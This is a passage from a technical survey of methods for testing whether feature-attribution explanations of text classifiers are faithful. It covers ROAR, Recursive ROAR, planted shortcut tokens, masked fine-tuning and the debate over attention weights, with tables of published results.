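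Text has the same problem. The usual way to blank out a word is to replace it with a mask token, a placeholder used in training models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn language by filling in masked words. That training typically masks 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens, according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), but a deletion curve runs to 100 per cent. After this training, developers fine-tune the model on its actual task, usually without masks, and it may lose what it learned about the mask token. When Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked every token, RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common label. A model that treated masks as missing information should have done at least as well as that.

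Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but think Hooker and colleagues gave the wrong reason for it. They argue that a particular trained model's confidence clearly fell because words were replaced, and that asking how it would have responded if masked text had been familiar means asking about a different model.

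They themselves object that the result depends on things that nobody wants an explanation to reflect. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output therefore depends mostly on accidents, such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose that two training runs both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. Leave-one-out then scores "awful" at 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

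The same argument applies to explanations and to the tests of them, because both use the model's output on damaged text. Hase and colleagues themselves point out that the fall in confidence is a real fact about the single model being tested. The objection still holds, because people who read a heat map expect it to show what the model learned from its data, and part of the fall has other causes.

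A gentler way of removing words might help. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods: deleting the token, replacing its embedding with zeros, inserting a mask token, averaging over plausible substitutes, and blocking other positions from attending to it. Some produced inputs closer to the training data, but the choice of method made much less difference than training the model on inputs with words removed. The toolkit *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which partly perturb each word instead of removing it completely.

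### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to retrain the model each time. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Compute importance scores for every example in the training set and the test set.
2. Remove the top-scored 10 per cent of each example.
3. Train a new model on the damaged training set and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set.
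4. Repeat with larger shares removed, and compare the resulting curve with the curve for random removal.

Each new model has trained on damaged examples, so it should no longer make errors just because the input is damaged. If its accuracy still falls, the removed parts probably carried information that the task needs.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still dropped quickly, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone. In ROAR tests on real photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than random at finding the pixels that mattered.

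But if accuracy does not fall, there are two possible reasons. Either the method picked unimportant parts, or it picked important parts whose information also exists elsewhere in the input. Madsen and colleagues, in their 2021 study of importance measures, illustrate the problem with the review from the example above. Suppose that a faithful method gives "great" the highest score and "movie" the next highest. ROAR masks them in that order:

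- 0 per cent: The movie is great. I really liked it.
- 10 per cent: The movie is [mask]. I really liked it.
- 20 per cent: The [mask] is [mask]. I really liked it.

The new model can still get the label right from "I really liked it". Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the explanation method look unfaithful even though the original model may well have relied on "great".

Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores after every round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model has to rely on "liked". A faithful method then gives "liked" the highest score, so the next round masks it too, and accuracy falls. On the artificial dataset with 16 features, Recursive ROAR gave exactly the same curve as removing the informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did not. On medical records with much repeated information, only the recursive version showed that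 gradients were faithful.

To compare methods, Madsen and colleagues reduce each pair of curves to one number, the relative area between curves (RACU):

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate on full texts and 50 per cent accurate with every word masked. With half the words masked, its accuracy is 80 per cent if the words are chosen at random and 65 per cent if they are the ones the explanation method rates most important. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average gap of 7.5 points between the two curves. An ideal method would lower accuracy to 50 per cent immediately, for an average gap of 25 points, so the RACU is 7.5/25, or 30 per cent. A score of zero means the method did no better than random choice, and a negative score means that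 accuracy fell less when the supposedly important words were masked than when random ones were.

### What Recursive ROAR found

The study covered four importance measures, eight datasets and two kinds of model. One model was RoBERTa, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention step on top. SST and IMDB are film reviews, Anemia and Diabetes are medical records, SNLI is natural language inference, and the three bAbI tasks are artificial reading puzzles. The table gives RACU in per cent.

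| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: input × gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
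| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method scores highest for every task and model. For RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients has the highest score on both sets of film reviews and on SNLI, and the lowest on all three puzzles. The model can matter as much as the task. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scores −13.9 for the LSTM and 56.7 for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, and that nobody can recommend one method in general. Developers therefore have to test the methods on their own model and task.

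Attention scored highest for the LSTM on five of the eight datasets, which is better than its reputation suggests. However, this LSTM has only one set of attention weights, so the result does not apply to models with dozens of attention heads. Integrated Gradients needs extra computation, which often did not improve its score.

Some of the differences are too uncertain to interpret. On the Anemia records, the 95 per cent interval for input × gradient with RoBERTa runs from about −14 to 32. Integrated Gradients scored −27.9 on bAbI-3, with an interval from about −77 to −10, so it is clearly bad there, but how bad is uncertain. The LSTM also got only 60 per cent of the bAbI-3 questions right, so the scores there are for explanations of a model that had not really learned the task. The pattern on SNLI and the film reviews is more certain because the intervals are much narrower.

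The curves also show that accuracy tends to fall most when the first 10 or 20 per cent of the tokens are removed, after which the rankings become noisy. The few darkest words in a heat map may therefore be more reliable than small differences in shade.

One problem with retraining is that the masks can reveal the correct class. The scores explain why a text belongs to its correct class, so in negative reviews the method marks "bad" as important and the test masks it. "Bad" then remains only in positive reviews, and a new model can learn that it means positive. This raises the model's accuracy and makes the method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak cannot make a method look more faithful, so a good score is still evidence of faithfulness. Another problem is that the form of a heat map can affect its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports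 a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

Because every point on the curve comes from a new model, the test can only show how well a method usually works for that type of model on that dataset, not whether it correctly explains the particular model that a bank or hospital has installed. With nine levels of masking and five runs at each, one score in the table also requires training about 45 models. That is feasible for RoBERTa, but Madsen and colleagues expected it to be difficult for large language models. The test is infeasible for slow explanation methods such as SHAP, because they would have to explain every text in the dataset.

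### Planting a known answer

Another approach is to train a model whose reasons for its predictions are known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial clues in real training data and checked whether attribution methods could find them. Each clue gave the model a shortcut, a simple rule that gives the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Models can also learn shortcuts without planted clues. For example, classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to rely on a rating such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

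They invented tokens that did not occur in the original data and used them in three rules:

- In the single-token rule, the token #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- In the token-in-context rule, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For each rule, the researchers copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. Adding these copies enlarged the training data by 20 per cent. For the two rules that need two tokens, they also scattered single tokens through the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model could not rely on the presence of a strange token alone to predict the label.

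The method only works if the model uses the planted rule. To check this, Bastings and colleagues tested models on texts whose labels depended entirely on the rule. Models trained with the planted rule labelled at least 99.7 per cent of these texts correctly, while otherwise identical models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance. Nothing else in the texts predicted the label, so the models trained with the rule must have relied on the planted tokens.

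The score for an attribution method is its precision, the share of its one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The table gives the range of scores over three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and toxic comments.

| Method | LSTM, one-token rule | LSTM, two-token rules | BERT, one-token rule | BERT, two-token rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
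| Gradient, average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

For BERT, the simplest method, the gradient, is the best by a wide margin when each token's gradient values are combined by taking their norm. This finds nearly every planted token. Averaging the values, which ranks words exactly as summing them would, misses more than half. Papers often leave out software settings like this one, but here it matters more than the choice between gradients and LIME.

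Success on an easy rule did not guarantee success on a slightly harder one. In the LSTM, input × gradient always found the planted token when a single token determined the label, but its precision fell to 0.35 when two tokens determined the label together in long reviews. A precision near 0.5 on a two-token rule usually means that the method found one token and missed the other. The missed token's position in the ranking can vary a lot. With the ordered-pair rule on toxic comments, the norm and the average had similar precision for the LSTM, but to find both tokens a user had to read down to the 13th word on average with one and to the 21st with the other.

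The out-of-distribution problem also affects the choice of settings for explanation methods. LIME worked better on BERT in most cases when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning had exposed the model to unknown words but not to masks. For BERT on short reviews with the one-token rule, changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zeros to the mask token raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71, which was still well below the precision of the plain gradient norm.

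This ranking conflicts with the one from Recursive ROAR, where Integrated Gradients beat the gradient norm for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on both sets of film reviews. The models and settings differ somewhat, and so does the task. A planted token decides the label alone or with one other token, and the method has to put it at the top. Doing that well does not imply that the method can also put the many weak clues in an ordinary review in a sensible order, or the reverse.

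A developer who suspects that a BERT classifier has learned to rely on a few telltale words can act on the planted-token results directly. The results are harder to use for other purposes. Madsen and colleagues consider planting the most valid alternative to their own test, but they point out that a model may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on texts without one. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment on a single trained model, and only on English texts with two possible labels.

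### Training a model to be testable

Masked text may confuse a model that has never seen any. Hase and colleagues addressed this by adding a second copy of every training text, with words randomly removed so that only 5 to 50 per cent remained. The models became much more robust to missing words, while their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Unlike retraining, this method needs only one model, and people can test the same model they use.

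Madsen, Reddy and Chandar developed the idea into a complete procedure for RoBERTa. In each training step, they left half of the examples unchanged and masked tokens in the other half, choosing a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each text. This did not reduce accuracy on the 16 datasets they tested. To check whether masked texts were still unusual inputs for the model, they compared its internal activations on these texts with their usual range. They did this separately for each attribution method, because each method masks particular words rather than random ones. Many masked texts fell outside the range after ordinary fine-tuning, but almost all stayed inside it after the new procedure, except on a few datasets at 100 per cent masking.

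The faithfulness test is then Recursive ROAR without the retraining. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mask the top-scored words, compute the scores again, mask more, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking. They tested nine measures, some in two versions. A signed version separates words that support the label from words that count against it, while an absolute version ranks words only by the size of their influence. Here are some of the RACU scores, with the earlier scores from retraining where they exist.

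| Method | SST-2 film reviews, masked training | SST-2, retraining | bAbI-2 puzzle, masked training | bAbI-2, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Scores can exceed 100 because the scale treats a model's performance with every word masked as the worst possible, and signed methods can push performance below that. These methods mask only the words that support the label. If a mostly favourable review says that the ending was dull, eventually little except "dull" is left unmasked and the model predicts the wrong label, which is worse than guessing. Absolute methods cannot have this effect, so comparing the two kinds is not entirely fair.

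Methods that work by masking were the most faithful throughout. Beam search goes furthest because it searches directly for the masking order that does the most damage, so it optimizes for the test itself. Hase and colleagues found something similar. Of the methods they compared, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, only their own search method consistently beat trying random sets of words with the same amount of computation.

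Some methods search directly for the words whose masking most damages the model's output. On an ordinary model, this may be an unfair advantage, because the search could find whichever gaps confuse the model most. If the model has learned to handle masked text, the damage is a fair measure of how much it needed the words, and a method that measures the damage directly should score best. But a high score shows only that the method predicts the effects of masking well, not how the model combined the words.

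On the bAbI-2 puzzle, Integrated Gradients scored well below the gradient norm with retraining, but the two were level with masked training. Some of the variation in faithfulness between tasks in the earlier study may therefore have come from the models' trouble with masks or from leaks during retraining, rather than from the attribution methods. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ as well as the tests. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar could not measure how much their training improved the explanations, because the test isn't valid without that training.

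One paper lists six requirements for a good test of faithfulness. The test should assume no known true explanation, examine the actual model on single texts, use only the original data, use only inputs of a kind the model knows, avoid repeated training, and work for any classification task. Ordinary deletion tests give the model unfamiliar inputs. Retraining tests examine a different model and require repeated training, and planted shortcuts change both the data and the model. Masked fine-tuning meets all six requirements, but only if the developer decided in advance to make the model testable. It also suits models that learned by filling in masks, whereas most text generators learned by predicting the next word and have no mask token. Researchers testing self-explanations have tried to work around this by telling such a model in the prompt that some words have been redacted.

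Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took masked training into text generation with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion trained numbers. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked words at every masking rate from none to all. They define an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions, which they call agreement and validity:

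- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, for example by masking a word. If the scores imply a change of Δ̂ in the output and the real change is Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.

A gradient fails on agreement because the effect of a tiny change to the input may not match the effect of removing a word. Leave-one-out does remove words, but an ordinary model wasn't trained on inputs with words blanked out, so the method fails on validity.

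The definition requires one to say which interventions the scores should predict, because a method can be faithful for one kind of change and not for another. In the two-word review "not good", leave-one-out exactly predicts the effect of removing only "good", while Integrated Gradients gets the direction wrong. Integrated Gradients exactly predicts the effect of removing both words, but leave-one-out does not. Leave-one-out's scores add up to −4, which implies that the model's score will rise from −1 to 3, but the empty text scores 0.

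Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments with smaller models, the loss in performance from making a model interpretable was small and did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. These results are good evidence that developers can build interpretable models without giving up much performance. They are weaker evidence about word scores, because all four interpretability measures concern a separate part of the model that represents human concepts such as "sports" or "election law", and none tests whether the word scores predict the effect of masking a word.

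For word scores, the model uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token as its baseline. Unlike a vector of zeros, the mask token has a meaning from training. But in training each word is either fully masked or left intact, while Integrated Gradients averages over blends of the word and the mask. The method therefore has to assume that these blends are valid inputs, as the intact word and the mask are.

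### Why agreement between methods proves little

Madsen and colleagues argue that the correlation between two explanation methods, whether high or low, doesn't show if either is faithful, because the method used for comparison may itself be unfaithful. For instance, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on "not good", and both are wrong about what happens without "good". Early studies of attention compared its weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and took the low correlations as a sign that attention was unfaithful. The evidence for attention rollout in the verb experiment also relied on this kind of comparison.

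When explanation methods disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one to believe. Bastings and colleagues describe a BERT sentiment classifier and a review that mentions Eastwood. Gradient norm scored "eastwood" highest of the words in the sentence, LIME and input × gradient scored it lowest, and Integrated Gradients scored it in between. A developer who wanted to know whether the model had a bias about the actor could have found support for any answer.

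In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed measured both agreement and causal effects in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They scored a model's internal features instead of words. They used 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early text generator, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into many separate features. They trained two small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient to score how much each feature mattered. They then changed 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far each change shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

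For the more complex of the two classifiers, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the real effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none differed reliably from zero. Methods can agree simply because they do similar arithmetic. For the simpler, linear classifier, the three formulas become identical, so the methods agree perfectly, yet their correlation with the direction of the real effects was −0.05.

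The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods, because the scores explain the small classifiers while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of the next word. SHAP could describe exactly what a classifier relies on and still predict GPT-2's behaviour poorly, if the classifier uses information that GPT-2 ignores at that point. The low correlations therefore don't prove that SHAP misdescribes the classifier, but they do show that three methods can agree with one another and still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

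The size and direction of an effect also needed separate tests. Scores for individual sentences indicated direction more accurately than scores averaged over many sentences, but they were no better at indicating size once Xie and Al-Moubayed counted only the features that were active in the sentence. With the more complex classifier, the averaged scores did better on size, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the individual scores.

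Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a clause that expressed a sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting the only emotional word from a sentence. They scored each method on how well it identified the features that the edit had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion affects many features, but changes each too little to stand out. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, but if the pattern holds more widely, attribution will be better at showing the influence of something in a text than of something missing from it.

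## Text classification and sentence-pair tasks

Researchers disagree about how well explanation methods work even on text classifiers. The longest argument is about attention weights. It began with models that read a single text and soon shifted to whether tasks with two texts are different.

### The dispute over attention weights

By 2019, many papers showed heat maps of attention weights and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on classification, question answering and natural language inference. They mainly used LSTMs with a single attention step.

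Jain and Wallace first measured the rank correlation of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on film reviews, but only about 0.1 on a task that separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with each other, by more than 0.2 on average. In a simple model that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was much higher, between 0.65 and 0.81 on every classification dataset. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the low correlations, because it mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each position, while the heat map assigns that position's weight to a single word.

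In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and replaced the attention weights. In a review that called a film a "waste of time", the model had put a high weight on "waste". They found a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the original weights at random changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible, so explaining the prediction by either one is misleading. The main exception was a task with medical records. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few telltale words decide those cases.

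Different weights can lead to the same prediction. Suppose that three positions would contribute −4, −2 and 0 to the score if each had all the weight. Putting all the weight on the middle one gives −2, but so does splitting it evenly between the other two. The film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, and a classifier with two labels reduces each review to one number, so many different sets of weights usually give the same result. If the LSTM has also spread the sentiment over the whole text, so that the positions would contribute −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9, any weights give about −2.

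Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested attention by an easier standard, requiring the weights to identify only the important inputs to the attention step, not the important words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. In models that weigh whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, setting the highest weight to zero left the label unchanged in more than 84 per cent of texts on every dataset.

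They then removed inputs one after another until the label changed. Removing inputs in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, and ranking them by gradient often took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. The comparison favours gradients somewhat, because these gradients measure how the decision responds to a change in each attention weight, which is close to what the test measures. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM.

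Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but not the experiment with replaced weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that other explanations can exist without making it false.

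To make the test fairer, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while paying attention to different words. Training minimised

loss = difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in attention weights

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on different attention. Such models exist. On film reviews, one matched the original's accuracy while its weights differed by an average of 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. However, the weights were much harder to change this way than one text at a time.

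Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word without its context. With equal weights, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 on film reviews and 0.40 on the diabetes records. With the original LSTM's weights, it rose to 0.91 and 0.75. With weights from the imitating models, it was 0.70 and 0.50. The original weights therefore contain information about which words indicate the label. But a word that helps the second model predict the label isn't necessarily one that the first model relied on.

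They also pointed out that some of the datasets were poor test cases for attention as an explanation, because models performed almost as well on them without learned attention weights. Fixing all the attention weights at the same value before training lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records.

The critics' evidence justifies the warning that a high attention weight in an LSTM does not show that the prediction depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but nobody in the dispute showed that they are faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful, and that their results should make anyone looking for a faithful one cautious.

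### One text or two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought that the critics had generalised from an unusual case. When an LSTM classifier reads a single text, the attention score of word *i* is

score(*i*) = *c* · tanh(*W* *hᵢ* + *b*)

where *hᵢ* is the vector at that position and *c*, *W* and *b* are fixed after training. Each score depends only on the word's own vector, so attention works like a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. In a sentence-pair task, the score also depends on a vector *q* that summarises the other text:

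score(*i*) = *c* · tanh(*W*₁ *hᵢ* + *W*₂ *q*)

If the premise is "A man plays the guitar outdoors", the model can give more weight to "guitar" when the hypothesis mentions an instrument and to "outdoors" when it says that the man is at home. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning in sentence-pair tasks like this one, but not in the classification of single texts.

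The conclusion about single texts does not follow from the formula, because a gate that lets "waste" through and holds back "the" still shows which vectors reached the classifier. The formula does show that the attention step has less to do when there is only one text. This gives a testable prediction that damaging the weights should reduce accuracy less in that case.

Vashishth and colleagues made all the weights equal, drew them at random, or shuffled the learned weights among the words. They tested equal and random weights both in models trained with them and in models given them only after training. Random weights had nearly the same effect as equal ones, so the table omits them. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in translation, where they are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

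| Task and dataset | Normal score | Equal weights from the start of training | Equal weights only after training | Shuffled weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
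| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation (News Commentary) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Across four classification datasets and two model designs, training with equal weights lowered scores by about half a point on average. The paper's text gives the average relative loss as 0.1 per cent, but its table implies about 0.6 per cent. Shuffling the weights of a trained classifier lowered scores by 4.2 points, which is much smaller than the losses on the other tasks but not negligible.

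The translation models turned English into German one word at a time and computed a new set of attention weights over the English sentence for each German word. With equal weights, the model gets the same average of the English sentence at every step. A model trained this way still reached 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k, a collection of image descriptions, so it had partly learned to translate without attention. Shuffling the attention weights of a normally trained model reduced its score to 1.6. Across the two datasets in the table and two designs of attention, training with equal weights lowered the score by 51 per cent on average.

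The huge drop in accuracy on SNLI has a simpler cause than the paper suggests. As Vashishth and colleagues describe their basic model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's vectors, so the hypothesis affects the prediction only by changing the weights. If the weights are always equal, the classifier has no information about the hypothesis and can do little better than guess. Its accuracy was 33.9 per cent on a task with three almost equally common labels. The result therefore confirms that the task can't be done without the hypothesis, but it is very little evidence about whether a heat map of the weights explains the answer.

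Even a model that needs attention to be accurate may have weights that do not explain its decisions. For example, a sentence-pair model could use the weights as a code, putting all the weight on the first word of the premise if the hypothesis follows, on the last word if the hypothesis contradicts the premise, and on a word in the middle otherwise. Shuffling these weights would ruin the model's accuracy. But the heat map might highlight "A" or "outdoors" only because of the word's position, and it would not show which words the model had compared. A real model is unlikely to be this extreme, but accuracy tests cannot rule out milder versions.

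Vashishth and colleagues also showed annotators the three words with the highest weights and asked whether those words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, annotators judged the words relevant in 84 per cent of film reviews and 98.5 per cent of bAbI reading puzzles. Shuffling the weights lowered the model's accuracy on these samples from 91 to 84 per cent for the reviews and from 98 to 24 per cent for the puzzles. The judgements measure only plausibility, and the fall in accuracy only confirms that the model depends on its weights for the puzzles.

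Other results only partly support the division between single-text and two-text tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training models to have deliberately different attention worked for classification but failed for question answering and natural language inference, as expected if those tasks constrain the attention weights more tightly. But in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the correlation between attention and gradients was about as weak on SNLI (0.36 to 0.42) as on short film reviews (0.38 to 0.40), and lower still on the question-answering datasets (0.17 to 0.30).

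The diabetes records don't fit this division well. Each record is a single text, yet the model in those experiments relied on its attention weights, and in Recursive ROAR attention scored as high on these records as on one of the bAbI puzzles. The number of texts may therefore matter less than whether the answer depends on just a few words.

The contrast between tasks also disappeared when Vashishth and colleagues tested self-attention models, in which every token attends to the others. They shuffled the attention weights in progressively more layers of BERT for classification and sentence-pair tasks, and of a transformer for translation. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task. Their explanation is that a self-attention weight always depends on two tokens, so the gate argument no longer applies, even to a single text.

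This limits the argument to older models. It gives no reason to trust attention in current transformers more on sentence pairs than on single texts. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that their attention weights are good explanations of either, because shuffling attention in several layers disrupts the model's language processing as a whole. Shuffling most of its other internal numbers would probably do the same.

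### Is there a best method for classifiers?

Attention is only one candidate, and a wider comparison seemed to produce a winner. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, applied six methods to three datasets and three kinds of model: BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time. The datasets were SNLI, long film reviews and tweets. They scored each method on five properties:

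- agreement with the words that people had marked as important;
- faithfulness, in a test that masks the highest-scored words;
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence;
- whether two models that process a text similarly get similar explanations;
- whether two texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations.

When scores were averaged over the five properties, a gradient method came first or second for every combination of dataset and model. Gradient methods also needed little computation. On SNLI with BERT, estimating Shapley values took about 330 times as much computation as input × gradient. The result depended on how the software combined the numbers for each token, as it did with the planted tokens described earlier. On the same task, input × gradient averaged 0.80 with the norm and 0.36 with the mean.

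An average over five properties can hide a failure on one of them, so the next table shows only faithfulness for BERT, measured as the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | SNLI | Long film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input × gradient, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
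| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

Gradients clearly perform best on the two datasets of short texts. On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens, they do no better than random scores, and the other methods do worse. The convolutional network shows the same pattern. The exact order on long texts is uncertain because there are only 199 test reviews and results differ greatly between training runs, but these results give no reason to use gradients there. Leave-one-out possibly does poorly because removing a single word from such a long review hardly changes the output, so its ranking may be mostly noise.

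Other studies, including DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark and the tests on models trained with masked text, rank the methods differently. Atanasova and colleagues also did not test attention or Integrated Gradients, each of which came first on some tasks in Recursive ROAR. Their result therefore supports the gradient norm only as a sensible first choice for BERT-like classifiers of short texts. The planted-token tests also suggest this choice, and the method takes little compute. For long documents, a developer should first check that the chosen method beats random scores.

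### Words, pairs and phrases

Single-word scores cannot show that a model matched two phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" in the earlier fact-checking example. One way to measure a connection between words *a* and *b* is to ask whether removing both has a different effect from the two separate removals added together:

interaction(*a*, *b*) = *f*(full text) − *f*(without *a*) − *f*(without *b*) + *f*(without both)

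In the earlier example of "not good", this gives −1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −3, which is the shared term that the single-word methods divided in different ways. The drawback is that a reader has to make sense of many scores. A premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8 have 112 pairs across the two texts.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single words, word pairs and pairs of phrases. To find the phrases, they treated the words as points in a network, with the pair scores as the strength of the links, and used the Louvain algorithm to look for clusters of strongly linked words. Within each text, neighbouring words from the same cluster formed a phrase. Each phrase pair's score was the average of its word-pair scores.

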